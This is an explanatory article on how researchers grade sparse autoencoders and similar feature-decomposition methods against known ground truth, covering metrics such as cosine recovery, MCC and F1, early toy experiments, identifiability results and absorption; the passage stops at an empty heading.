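# Grading unsupervised feature decompositions against known ground truth

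## What is being graded, and how an answer key is used

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to split the internal signals of a larger one into parts that a person can examine one at a time. It learns without labels, so nobody specifies in advance which parts to look for. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Nobody has a list of the things an ordinary language model represents, so researchers cannot check the parts against one. They therefore also test SAEs and similar methods in settings where such a list exists and can serve as an answer key. Some build artificial data from ingredients they chose themselves. Others use a narrow language task whose relevant variables they know, or train a model on chess or Othello, where the rules determine the state of the board at every move.

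### Activations, features and superposition

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 2,304 activations per token at each layer. Examining them one by one is not very useful because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

The linear representation hypothesis proposes a different unit. On this view a property of the input corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, give a definition that amounts to

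$$x \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\, d_i$$

where $x$ is the activation, $d_i$ is the direction for property $i$, and $a_i$ measures how strongly the property is present. For most properties on most inputs $a_i$ is zero: the average sentence is not in French and does not mention a dog. A feature is a property that the model represents, or one that an experimenter has planted in artificial data.

A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for at most 2,304 directions at right angles to one another. A model can represent more features than that if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Shi and colleagues describe the smallest case, in which two features share a single dimension. One feature raises the activation by 1 and the other lowers it by 1, so +1 means the first is present and −1 means the second is. If both occur at once, they cancel, and the result is the same 0 as when neither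 is present. If each feature occurs independently on 5% of inputs, both occur on one input in 400, and a decoder that assigns the positive part to one feature and the negative part to the other captures about 95% of each feature's variance. A purely linear readout captures at most 50%, however rare the features are.

So superposition hurts the model's performance little when features are sparse. But it makes the features harder to recover, since a standard method such as principal component analysis returns at most as many directions as there are dimensions.

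A neuron can respond to several features without superposition. For example, two features can lie at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the features do not overlap.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the activation $x$ into $L$ numbers $z_1, \dots, z_L$, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each number by a learned direction $w_j$ and adds up the results:

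$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{L} z_j\, w_j + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The $b$ terms are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Each learned unit is a latent: a candidate for a feature, and no more than a candidate until somebody has checked it. The full set of directions $w_j$ is the dictionary. In SAEs for language models the dictionary is usually much larger than the number of dimensions, often 32 times as large or more. Training minimises

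$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

that is, the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty $S$ on using too many latents, with $\lambda$ setting the exchange rate between the two. The average number of latents active on one input is the L0. The reasoning behind the method is that if activations really are sparse sums of feature directions, then the best sparse reconstruction ought to use those same directions. The tests with answer keys exist to find out whether it does.

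Six variants recur in these tests. They differ mainly in how they keep the number of active latents down.

- L1 penalises the sum of the latents' values, which also shrinks the values of latents that ought to be active.
- Gated uses one path to decide whether a latent fires and another to set its strength, and penalises the firing path alone.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty.
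- BatchTopK makes the same cut across a whole batch, so that some inputs use more than $k$ latents and others fewer.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, below which the latent stays at zero.
- Matryoshka trains nested portions of the dictionary, each of which must reconstruct the activation unaided, to encourage general features to settle in the early latents.

No term in the loss refers to features. A researcher can compute the error and the L0 on any model whatever, and papers usually report the error as explained variance:

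$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|^2}$$

An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average activation every time. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a limit in which an SAE achieves perfect reconstruction at the lowest possible L0 with a dictionary that has no structure. If an SAE has unlimited latents and only one fires at a time, it can place a latent wherever an activation falls. Real SAEs are nowhere near this limit, but a better score on both measures still need not mean a dictionary closer to the model's features.

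In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) describes how researchers compare SAE designs on proxy scores because nobody knows a language model's true features. Later work builds on the design that scores best, so if the proxies are poor, the field can spend years improving the wrong thing.

### Labels that train and labels that grade

Researchers can use labels during training or only afterwards. A linear probe needs them during training. The researcher collects activations, labels each one yes or no for some property, and fits a linear classifier to predict the label. This gives a direction for that one property and a measure of how well a linear readout can recover it.

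Shi and colleagues caution that a feature can be present even when the score is low. In the example of two features sharing one dimension, both are almost fully recoverable, but a linear readout captures only half the variance. They also caution that a high score does not show that the network uses the property, since even networks with random weights make many kinds of facts about their inputs linearly readable. In addition, a probe can find only properties that its builder labeled. The same limit applies to a supervised dictionary, a set of directions that researchers compute from labels for several properties at once and use as a reference for unsupervised methods.

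An SAE trains on unlabelled activations, and labels are used only after training. Gao and colleagues, for example, compiled 61 yes-or-no classification datasets on properties they expected a good SAE to find, such as sentiment or the language of a text. For each dataset, they tried every latent as a one-variable classifier and recorded the best result. The labels therefore had no effect on what the SAE learned, but they were used to choose which latent to match to each property. Some matching step is unavoidable because latents come without names, though a large dictionary offers many chances of a good match. Gao and colleagues identify a more serious limitation in the test's strong assumptions about which features are natural. If a model's boundary between positive and negative sentiment differs from that of the people who labelled the dataset, a faithful latent will score poorly.

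### Grading the directions

Where the experimenter planted the features, the simplest check is whether the dictionary contains their directions. The cosine of two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. For each planted feature, the maximum cosine similarity is its cosine with the closest direction in the dictionary:

$$R_i = \max_{j}\; \frac{d_i \cdot w_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|w_j\|}$$

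Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and also count how many planted features exceed a cosine of 0.8. This count is a recovery rate, and it depends on the threshold the researcher chooses.

The score also depends on whether one averages over planted features or learned units. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) averages over learned units, taking each unit's maximum similarity to any planted feature, and computes a separate recovery rate for the planted features.

 

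Both the average over latents and the average over planted features are necessary. Suppose the planted directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE has learned (1, 0) twice. Each latent matches a planted feature perfectly, so the average over latents is 1.0. The average over planted features is only 0.5, because no latent resembles (0, 1). Reporting only the average over latents would hide the fact that half the features are missing.

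Averaging over planted features can also mislead. Suppose the planted directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the SAE has learned (1, 1, 0)/√2, which is a blend of the two, and (0, 0, 1), which is orthogonal to both. The blend is the best match for both planted features, with a cosine of 0.71 to each, so the average is 0.71 even though the dictionary contains neither feature.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) rules out this double use. It pairs latents with planted features one to one, picks the set of pairs $M$ with the highest total similarity, and averages:

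$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} |d_i \cdot w_j|$$

with all directions scaled to length 1. In the example only one planted feature can have the blend. The other must take (0, 0, 1), with a cosine of zero, and the MCC comes to 0.35.

| Score | (1, 0) learned twice | Two features blended |
|---|---|---|
| Average best cosine over latents | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| Average best cosine over planted features | 0.5 | 0.71 |
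| Share of planted features above 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| MCC | 0.5 | 0.35 |

The MCC comes from work on recovering source signals, where it is the correlation between each true signal and its estimate across samples, as *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) recounts. The name is a little misleading in the SAE literature, where the MCC usually compares directions and ignores the signals. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) defines it that way for a known dictionary and applies the same formula to two SAEs from separate training runs. The second use needs no answer key, but it measures whether the runs agree, which they can do even when both are wrong.

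*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a large synthetic benchmark, adopts the definition of MCC from Song and colleagues, which divides the sum by the smaller of $L$ and $N$. An SAE with 4 latents can therefore score a perfect 1.0 against 16 planted features while missing 12 of them. This is fair to a small dictionary, which has no room for the other 12, but it means that MCC is not the share of features found.

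When planted directions overlap, the realistic floor for a score is above zero, because a latent that has learned the wrong feature still gets partial credit for the right one. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026), one learned direction can resemble several planted ones when the planted directions are highly correlated, so the paper compares methods only within each level of correlation.

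### Grading the firing pattern

A latent may point the right way and still be active on the wrong inputs. To grade its firing, researchers treat it as a yes-or-no detector. Let TP be the number of inputs on which the latent fires and the feature is present, FP the number on which it fires without the feature, and FN the number on which the feature is present and the latent stays silent. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

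Plain accuracy would be a poor measure here because features are rare. If 100 of 10,000 inputs contain the feature, a latent that fires on all 100 and on 100 others has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, but an accuracy of 99%. A latent that never fires also has an accuracy of 99%, with a recall of zero.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assign each latent to the planted feature whose direction it matches best, compute its F1, and average over latents. Duplicates are a problem again here, because two copies of one perfect detector would average 1.0 while the other feature went undetected. They therefore also report uniqueness, the number of different features matched divided by the number of latents. For the SAE that learned (1, 0) twice, uniqueness is 0.5.

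A latent's direction comes from the decoder and its firing from the encoder, so a latent can match a feature's direction without firing when that feature is present. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a toy model to represent 32 features in 8 dimensions, then trained SAEs on its activations. The model kept 22 of the features. Bal counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had an absolute cosine of at least 0.90 with it. In a deliberately poor SAE, the matching latent never fired when its feature was present for 17 of the 22 recovered features, compared with 2 of 22 in a well-trained SAE.

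Bal traces part of the problem to pairs of features that point in opposite directions, like the two that share one dimension. A latent pointing up has an absolute cosine of 1 with both features, but a ReLU encoder lets it fire only for the upward one. The downward feature therefore passes the direction test even though the latent cannot detect it. Bal's paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher on a very small model, and he offers the numbers as a calibration for the easy case. But the geometry does not depend on the model's size, which is a good reason to check whether a given study used signed or absolute cosines.

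The best L0 can also differ between the two grades. In Chanin's tests on synthetic data, MCC stayed high as SAEs used more latents per input, while F1 declined beyond a clear optimum for most designs. Choosing L0 for the best directions would therefore not always give the best firing.

### Where an answer key comes from

Experimenters get the most complete answer key when they plant the features themselves. They pick the directions, decide how often each feature fires, and generate activations by summing the active features, so they know the right answer for every input. They do not know how closely the data resemble a real network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their generator assumes features are linear directions, that its correlations and hierarchies are simplifications, and that nobody can say what number of features or degree of overlap would be realistic. They argue that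 the test is still useful as a lower bound, because they think an SAE that fails where the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction has little hope of working on a language model. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the generator is no harder than a real model in any respect that matters, and nobody can check that directly.

Features planted in the inputs of a small trained model may also be missing from its activations. Bal's model dropped 10 of its 32 features, so no method could have found those 10 in the activations.

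Researchers can instead infer a key from how a model performs a task. The standard example is indirect object identification, in which a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier studies identified the facts about the sentence that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, uses to do this, and those facts can serve as a key. The activations then come from a real language model, but the key is uncertain because it depends on the earlier analysis. The model may combine two of the listed facts into one feature, or use something the analysts left out.

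With board games, the rules supply the labels. A program can check thousands of facts about every chess position, such as whether a knight is on f3. Researchers can then measure how many of these facts at least one latent detects, or how much of the board can be reconstructed from all the latents together. But a network trained to predict moves may not represent every fact on the list. A linear probe can help distinguish a weak SAE from a fact that the model barely represents. It can't help with features that the model has but the rules don't mention, such as a plan of attack, and a latent that tracks one of these receives no credit.

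## The first recovery tests on synthetic activations

In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety company, published the interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They planted features in artificial activations, trained a very simple sparse autoencoder (SAE) on them, and checked whether it found the planted directions. They had thought it might well reconstruct the data without finding the directions, and were slightly surprised that it succeeded. Two teams took up the method in 2023, one of them at Anthropic. The report's specific numbers are now of only historical interest, since the SAE was an early L1 design and the language model in the second half was tiny. But that second half was also an early attempt to apply a result from data with known features to a model whose features were unknown.

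### Planting 512 directions in 256 dimensions

Sharkey and his co-authors drew 512 feature directions at random from the unit sphere in 256 dimensions. On average, 5 features fired per input, each with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the activation was the sum of their directions weighted by those strengths. The directions barely overlapped, because the typical cosine between two random directions in 256 dimensions is about 1/√256, or 0.06.

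They also made some features more common than others, and made some tend to fire together. To do this, they drew 512 numbers from a multivariate normal distribution with a random covariance matrix and converted each number to its percentile. They then multiplied the percentiles by a factor that decayed exponentially along the list of features, and rescaled the results so that 5 features would fire on average. They used each result as the probability that the corresponding feature fired, and sampled each feature separately.

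The correlations between features are weaker than they sound. A commenter pointed out that the procedure correlates the features' firing probabilities but then samples each feature independently, and the point was conceded in a reply. The features would co-occur more often than chance only if the probabilities were redrawn for each input, and the description mentions a single draw. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about features that do occur together.

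The SAE had a linear encoder followed by a ReLU, and a decoder whose directions all had length 1. By default it had 512 latents, one per planted feature. With $L$ latents, the loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{256}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{L} \sum_{j=1}^{L} |z_j|$$

The score was each planted feature's maximum cosine similarity to any direction in the dictionary, averaged over the planted features. A dictionary of 512 random directions would score about 0.19 on this data, so that is the realistic floor.

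### How recovery depended on the penalty and the dictionary size

With 512 latents, the SAE recovered the planted directions when $\lambda$ was between roughly 0.03 and 0.3. Above that range, too few latents fired. Below it, the SAE could still reconstruct the activations well, but its directions no longer matched the planted ones. Sharkey and colleagues concluded that reconstruction error alone was not enough to determine whether an SAE had found the features.

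They then fixed $\lambda$ at 0.1 and varied the size of the dictionary. Recovery was almost complete with 1 to 8 times as many latents as features, and declined slowly as the dictionary grew further. This was encouraging because it suggested that overestimating the number of features would do little harm. However, they acknowledge that an average over planted features does not account for redundant latents.

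Larger dictionaries also seemed to need a larger $\lambda$, and much of that effect came from the loss formula, which divides the penalty by the number of latents. Going from 512 latents to 4,096 therefore cuts the penalty on any given amount of firing to an eighth, and $\lambda$ has to grow in proportion to the dictionary to compensate. Charlie Steiner, a commenter, suspected such a division because the trend in the plot was so regular, and Sharkey later called the choice "pretty silly".

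The score also doesn't measure the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. Suppose a single latent with value $z$ reconstructs the number 2, and its loss is the squared error plus its own value, $(2 - z)^2 + z$. The loss is lowest at $z = 1.5$, a quarter below the correct value. The latent's direction can still be perfect, in which case its cosine score is 1.

The team also trained autoencoders without the penalty, to remove noise added to their inputs. These recovered the planted directions too, but usually a little less accurately and over a narrower range of settings. This experiment, reported in an appendix, used features that were all equally common and uncorrelated.

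### Three ways to do without the key

The team could identify the good range of $\lambda$ only because they had planted the features. For a language model, they needed another way to tell whether the settings were right, so they looked for signs that would have led them to the right settings on the toy data.

One was the number of dead latents, which on the toy data meant latents that had not fired in the last 500 training batches. Almost none appeared while the dictionary was no larger than the set of planted features. They began to appear when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too high. The largest dictionary with no dead latents at the highest penalty had 512 latents and a $\lambda$ of 0.177, inside the range where recovery was best.

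They also found that as $\lambda$ rose, both terms of the loss, the reconstruction error and the penalty, stayed nearly flat for a while and then changed abruptly. Recovery was high where the two flat stretches overlapped. This pattern helped them choose $\lambda$ but was harder to use for choosing the dictionary size.

The most influential idea was to compare dictionaries with each other. Only one dictionary is correct, the argument goes, and incorrect ones can differ in many ways, so two dictionaries trained from different random starts should match if both have found the features. The team measured agreement by finding each smaller-dictionary direction's highest cosine similarity with any direction in the larger dictionary, then averaging these values. If the smaller dictionary has too few latents, it has to blend features or leave out the rare ones, and agreement is low. If it has exactly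 enough, each of its directions has a counterpart in the larger dictionary. If both dictionaries are too large, the smaller one contains leftover directions that match nothing, and agreement drops again. Agreement should therefore peak at the correct size, and it did on the toy data.

Two dictionaries can agree and still both be wrong if a particular wrong dictionary minimizes the training loss. The toy data did not test this possibility, because the SAE learned the planted directions under good settings.

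### What happened in a small language model

The team next trained a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters on Wikipedia text. They then trained dictionaries of up to 102,400 latents on activations from its MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time, and looked for the same signs. Each block has 1,024 activations per token. The results for the second layer, which they considered roughly typical, were quite different from the toy results.

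| Sign | Toy data | Language model, second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Dead latents | Appear when the dictionary is too large or the penalty too high | None, even in the largest dictionaries |
| Shape of the loss | Flat stretch where recovery is good | A flat region near 32,000 latents, no obvious peak |
| Agreement with larger dictionaries | Peaks at the correct size | Never above about 0.4, with a faint ridge |

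An agreement of 0.4 is above the roughly 0.14 that random directions in 1,024 dimensions would score against a dictionary of 102,400 features, but it is far below what two copies of the same set of features would score.

The absence of dead latents suggested that the model had more than 100,000 features, though Sharkey and colleagues called this very weak evidence. They worried that extracting that many features per dimension from a large model might cost more than training it. They calculated over 400 features per dimension by dividing by the 256 dimensions of the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Dividing by the 1,024 activations on which they trained the SAE would give 100. Sharkey later regretted giving a figure because many people read too much into it. He also strongly suspected that the team had not trained the dictionaries for long enough,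 in which case some latents might not have had time to die.

The report draws no conclusion about whether the dictionaries contained the language model's features, but it lists possible reasons for the mismatch. The dictionaries may have been too small, or training may have stopped too early. The toy data may also have been too unlike real activations. It had only two features per dimension, no background noise, and directions with negative components, whereas MLP activations are usually positive. The most troubling possibility is that a real feature has no single consistent direction and is better described as a spread of directions. In that case, more training would not fix the mismatch, and an answer key with one direction per feature would be unsuitable for grading the dictionaries.

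### Later evidence about agreement

Logan Riggs and a co-author repeated the toy experiments and released their code in *Replication: Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. Sharkey and Braun had meanwhile moved to a much smaller transformer, with a 16-dimensional residual stream, and got more promising results. Riggs and his co-author confirmed these results on transformers with 32 dimensions. In *Replication: Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, they report many more than 32 directions that closely match directions in larger dictionaries.

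This makes the poor agreement found in 2022 look more like a problem of scale or training than a basic failure of the method. It does not establish that the matching directions were features of the transformer. The replicators took agreement as a good sign because it had accompanied correct recovery in toy models, but they could not test whether this held for the transformer, whose true features were unknown.

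*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026) supports Sharkey's suspicion about training time. In its experiments, SAEs on a small transformer trained for modular arithmetic reached their final reconstruction error by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). But agreement between TopK dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, about 2.4 times the level for random directions. A researcher who stops when the reconstruction error stops falling can therefore greatly underestimate the eventual agreement. A researcher who stops early can also overestimate it, because restarting dead latents during training, a common repair, raised agreement to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below the level of runs without the repair.

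Agreement between runs also ranks SAE designs differently from reconstruction. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 66,000 latents on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model, and compared three runs of each design. L1 SAEs reconstructed activations less well than TopK SAEs with the same number of active latents, but their directions were more consistent from run to run. The comparison covered only the 0.05% to 0.3% of latents that fired most strongly or most selectively, roughly 33 to 200 latents, so it doesn't show how consistent the rest were.

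### Toy networks that choose their own directions

Sharkey's team chose the planted directions at random. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), had trained small networks that settled on directions of their own. Shi and colleagues describe the set-up. The network receives a vector $f$ of $N$ feature values, compresses it into fewer dimensions with a matrix $W$, and tries to rebuild it:

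$$h = Wf = \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, W_i, \qquad \hat{f} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The column $W_i$ is the direction the network uses for feature $i$. An SAE trained on the activations $h$ can be graded against these columns, but the experimenter has to read them from the network's trained weights. As in Bal's toy model, training gives some features their own dimension, makes others share, and drops the rest, depending on how common and how important they are. A dropped feature has a column close to zero.

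Two features can also end up with the same direction. Shi and colleagues recount a calculation by Tom McGrath for two features in one hidden dimension. If both features are important and fire often, both weights can settle near 0.71, so the matrix has two columns but only one direction to recover. The activation is then about 0.71 times the sum of the two values, and the sum isn't enough to work out how much each feature contributed.

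Features that share dimensions often form regular shapes, such as opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature gets with

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_{j} (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. The value is 1 for a feature with its own dimension, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair, and 2/5 for each corner of a pentagon, where five features share two dimensions.

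In the comments on the 2022 report, Ryan Greenblatt asked why the team had not planted its features this way, which seemed more realistic to him. Sharkey answered that random directions in 256 dimensions are already spread out almost as evenly as possible, and that using them avoids training another large matrix. He later became less confident about this. Another comment suggested that a trained network with only two features per dimension would mostly produce opposite pairs, with a cosine of −1, whereas random directions have cosines near 0.06. If so, the 2022 SAE was never tested on the arrangement that training would have produced. But learned directions are not necessarily closer to a language model's, because the toy network only has to copy its input, while a language model also has to compute with what it stores.

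### When recovery is possible in principle

If the directions are known, the remaining task is to find which features are active on an input and how strongly. Results from compressed sensing (the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements) show that, with at most $k$ of $N$ features active and a suitable set of directions, a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(N/k)$ is enough to do this. For 5 active features out of 512, $k \log(N/k)$ is about 23. The constant of proportionality raises the requirement, but 256 dimensions was comfortably enough.

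An SAE has the harder task of finding the directions as well, and sparse firing makes this feasible. If only one feature fires at a time, all the activations lie on rays from the origin, and each ray points in the direction of one feature. If two fire at a time, the activations fill flat wedges between pairs of rays, and the rays are still visible as edges. As more features fire together, the wedges merge and the edges disappear. In the extreme case, where every feature fires on every input with normally distributed strength, the activations form an ellipsoidal cloud that infinitely many sets of directions fit equally well.

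The directions must not overlap too much. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. These directions add up to zero, so an input with all three features at equal strength looks exactly like an input with none.

Finally, the data must be varied. If two features always fire together in the same proportion, a single direction combining them accounts for all their activity, and more inputs of the same kind will not separate them.

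### A guarantee and its assumptions

Chen and colleagues turn these requirements into a theorem. They assume that activations are sums of feature directions with non-negative strengths, and add four conditions:

- No input contains more than a fixed number of features, however many features there are in total.
- When a feature is present, its average strength is not negligible.
- For any two features, the share of the first one's inputs that also contain the second is far below $1/\sqrt{N}$.
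- The cosine between any two directions is close to zero, and shrinks as the problem grows.

Under these conditions, the data determine the directions. Any other decomposition that meets the conditions can differ only in the order and length of the directions, or by splitting a feature into several pieces that add up to the original. This requires at least as many inputs as features.

Chen and colleagues also prove that training can find the right answer, at least for a simplified version of their method. The full method uses no sparsity penalty and adjusts each latent's offset until the latent fires on a chosen share $p$ of inputs. In the simplified version, the offset is fixed in advance and the latents learn without affecting one another. The proof also assumes that the feature directions are random draws from a normal distribution and that the features are roughly equally common and sufficiently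 strong. If there are enough latents, then with high probability every feature acquires a latent whose cosine with it approaches 1 as the number of features grows.

For 256 features, three of them active at equal strength on each input, and a $p$ of 0.01, the bound taken at face value requires about 256 million latents. An experiment with those settings used 2,048. The authors explain that in real training the latents do affect one another. Once one latent has learned a feature, that feature disappears from the reconstruction error, so the other latents learn something else. Recovery in the same experiment fell sharply when co-occurrence approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 6%, which supports the condition on co-occurrence.

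In a language model, researchers control the number of latents, the offsets and the amount of data. They cannot check the other assumptions, which concern features that nobody has listed. They do not know $N$, so they do not know the limit on co-occurrence. They cannot measure how often unknown features fire together or how much their directions overlap. They also cannot confirm that activations are sums of single directions. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent some quantities along curves or in several dimensions.

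The assumptions look doubtful where we can guess whether they hold. If a model had 100,000 features, co-occurrence would have to stay far below 0.3%, but separate features for Paris and France would surely exceed that. Roughly equal frequencies also seem implausible. The version of the method that Chen and colleagues recommend for language models gives different groups of latents different target rates, because a model may need both a common feature such as "cat" and a rare one such as "marmoset".

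The conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, and Chen and colleagues themselves saw good recovery at some settings that their theory does not cover. SAEs may therefore still recover the true features of language models, but the guarantee is not evidence that they do. According to Shi and colleagues, Cui and colleagues (2025) found that, in the cases they analysed, the best possible SAE recovers the true features only if they are extremely sparse. A toy model with a handful of features is enough to show how correlated and nested features can lead an SAE to learn the wrong directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later built such features into a much larger synthetic test.

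## Small toy models in which the training loss prefers the wrong features

An SAE can miss planted features because it trained badly or because a wrong dictionary has a lower loss than the correct one. In the second case, better training only makes the result worse. Researchers who plant the features can tell the two cases apart by comparing the loss of the correct dictionary with the loss of the one the SAE learned. For a toy model with two or four features, this takes a few lines of arithmetic.

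### Features that come in pairs

Demian Till had argued in a blog post that an L1 penalty should lead SAEs to learn common combinations of features, because using one latent for a combination adds less to the penalty than using two latents for its parts. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, using four planted features that can be thought of as two colours and two shapes. Every input contained one colour and one shape, and all four combinations were equally common.

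They first trained a small network, like those in *Toy Models of Superposition*, to compress the four features into two dimensions. The network placed the two colours at opposite ends of one axis and the two shapes at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis. They then trained SAEs on the network's activations.

Let red be (1, 0) and circle be (0, 1), so that a red circle is (1, 1). An SAE with the planted directions needs two latents at a value of 1 each, for an L1 norm of 2. An SAE with a latent along the diagonal needs only that latent, at a value of √2 (about 1.41). Both reconstruct the input perfectly, so the diagonal has the lower loss however weak the L1 penalty is.

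In the first experiment, the colour and the shape in an input always had the same strength. Only one of five SAEs with the same settings learned any planted direction. Anders and colleagues varied the learning rate and the penalty coefficient over two orders of magnitude each, and found just one combination that gave a mostly correct SAE. In the second experiment, the two strengths varied independently, and nearly all the SAEs learned the diagonals. This surprised the team, because most activations no longer lay on a diagonal. But the diagonals still give a lower average penalty. An input with strengths $a$ and $b$ has a penalty of $a + b$ with the planted directions and $\sqrt{2}\max(a, b)$ with the diagonals. If the strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, the averages are 1 and 0.94.

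The loss is harder to blame in the third experiment, where 75% of inputs contained a single feature. The SAEs found the planted directions more often, but not reliably at any setting. A lone feature of strength 1 has a sparsity penalty of 1 with the planted directions and 1.41 with the diagonals. Averaged over this mixture of inputs, the penalty is 1.25 with the planted directions and 1.41 with the diagonals. The planted directions have the lower average when more than about 59% of inputs contain a single feature. So if the network still stores the features at right angles, the correct dictionary has the lower loss, and the SAEs that missed it had settled on a worse solution. Till noticed a similar problem in the first experiment, where the best solution points exactly along the diagonals and few of the SAEs came close to it.

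In the comments, Logan Riggs pointed out that larger toy models had recovered their planted features, referring to the 2022 experiment by Sharkey and colleagues. Evan Anders replied that the experiment's scores were averages over all features, which could hide a few pairs that almost always occur together. Riggs agreed that someone would have to plant such pairs deliberately and look at them separately.

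Limiting the dictionary size probably helps when features combine freely. With ten colours and ten shapes, there are 20 features, each present on 10% of inputs, and 100 pairs, each present on 1%. A dictionary with 20 latents can't give each pair its own latent. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the planted features in that situation, but were less sure they would recover a colour that hardly ever appears without one particular shape.

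### Absorption

Some features occur only when a more general feature does. For example, wherever the word "short" appears, so does a word that starts with S. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls the general feature the parent and the specific one the child, and shows that an SAE can lower its loss by turning off the parent's latent whenever the child is present.

Suppose the parent and child have perpendicular unit directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, and both have strength 1 whenever they fire. The parent fires alone on 20% of inputs and together with its child on another 10%. With the true dictionary, the SAE uses one latent on the first group and two on the second, so its average L0 and L1 are both $0.2 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.4$. If the child's latent is replaced with one for the pair, pointing along $(d_1 + d_2)/\sqrt{2}$, the SAE uses only one latent on each group.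 L0 then falls to 0.3, and L1 falls to $0.2 \times 1 + 0.1 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.34$.

| | True dictionary | Dictionary with a latent for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| L1 cost | 0.4 | 0.34 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.85 |
| F1 of the parent's latent | 1 | 0.8 |

For this to work, the parent's latent must not activate when parent and child occur together. An encoder direction of $d_1 - d_2$ achieves this, since it gives 1 for the parent alone and 0 for the pair. The latent then appears to detect words that start with S but misses some of them, which Chanin and colleagues call absorption.

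The two kinds of grade reveal different errors. The parent's latent has exactly the right direction but misses a third of the parent's inputs. The child's latent fires on exactly the right inputs, but its cosine with the child's direction is only 0.71. A recovery count with a cosine threshold of 0.8 would therefore pass the parent and fail the child, although the parent's latent is the one that would mislead someone using it as a detector.

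Chanin and colleagues also prove that the SAE can slide from the true dictionary to the absorbed one without its loss ever rising. Let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). When both features fire, the parent's latent has a value of $1 - \delta$, and the child's latent supplies the rest of the parent's direction. The reconstruction is perfect at every step. With directions of length 1 and the frequencies above, the L1 cost is

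$$0.2 + 0.1\left[(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}\right]$$

which falls steadily from 0.4 to 0.34. Their own version leaves the length of the child's decoder direction free, so the cost falls further, to 0.3. Either way, an L1 SAE that started from the right answer would drift away from it.

They checked this by training SAEs with four latents on four features at right angles in 50 dimensions. One feature fired on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four fired independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one of the rarer features could fire only together with the common one, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two features.

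Absorption also persists in a weaker form when the pairing is less exact. In one variant, the parent's strength varied, but the child's latent adds the two directions in a fixed proportion, so the parent's latent has to make up any difference. The parent's latent fired at 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and did not fire when the parent's strength was 0.75. In another variant, the parent was absent in 5% of the child's appearances. The parent's latent then fired at 0.67 when both were present and at 1.00 when the parent was alone. A yes-or-no measure such as F1 would count the 0.67 as correct, so it can miss this weaker absorption.

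### The first letters of words

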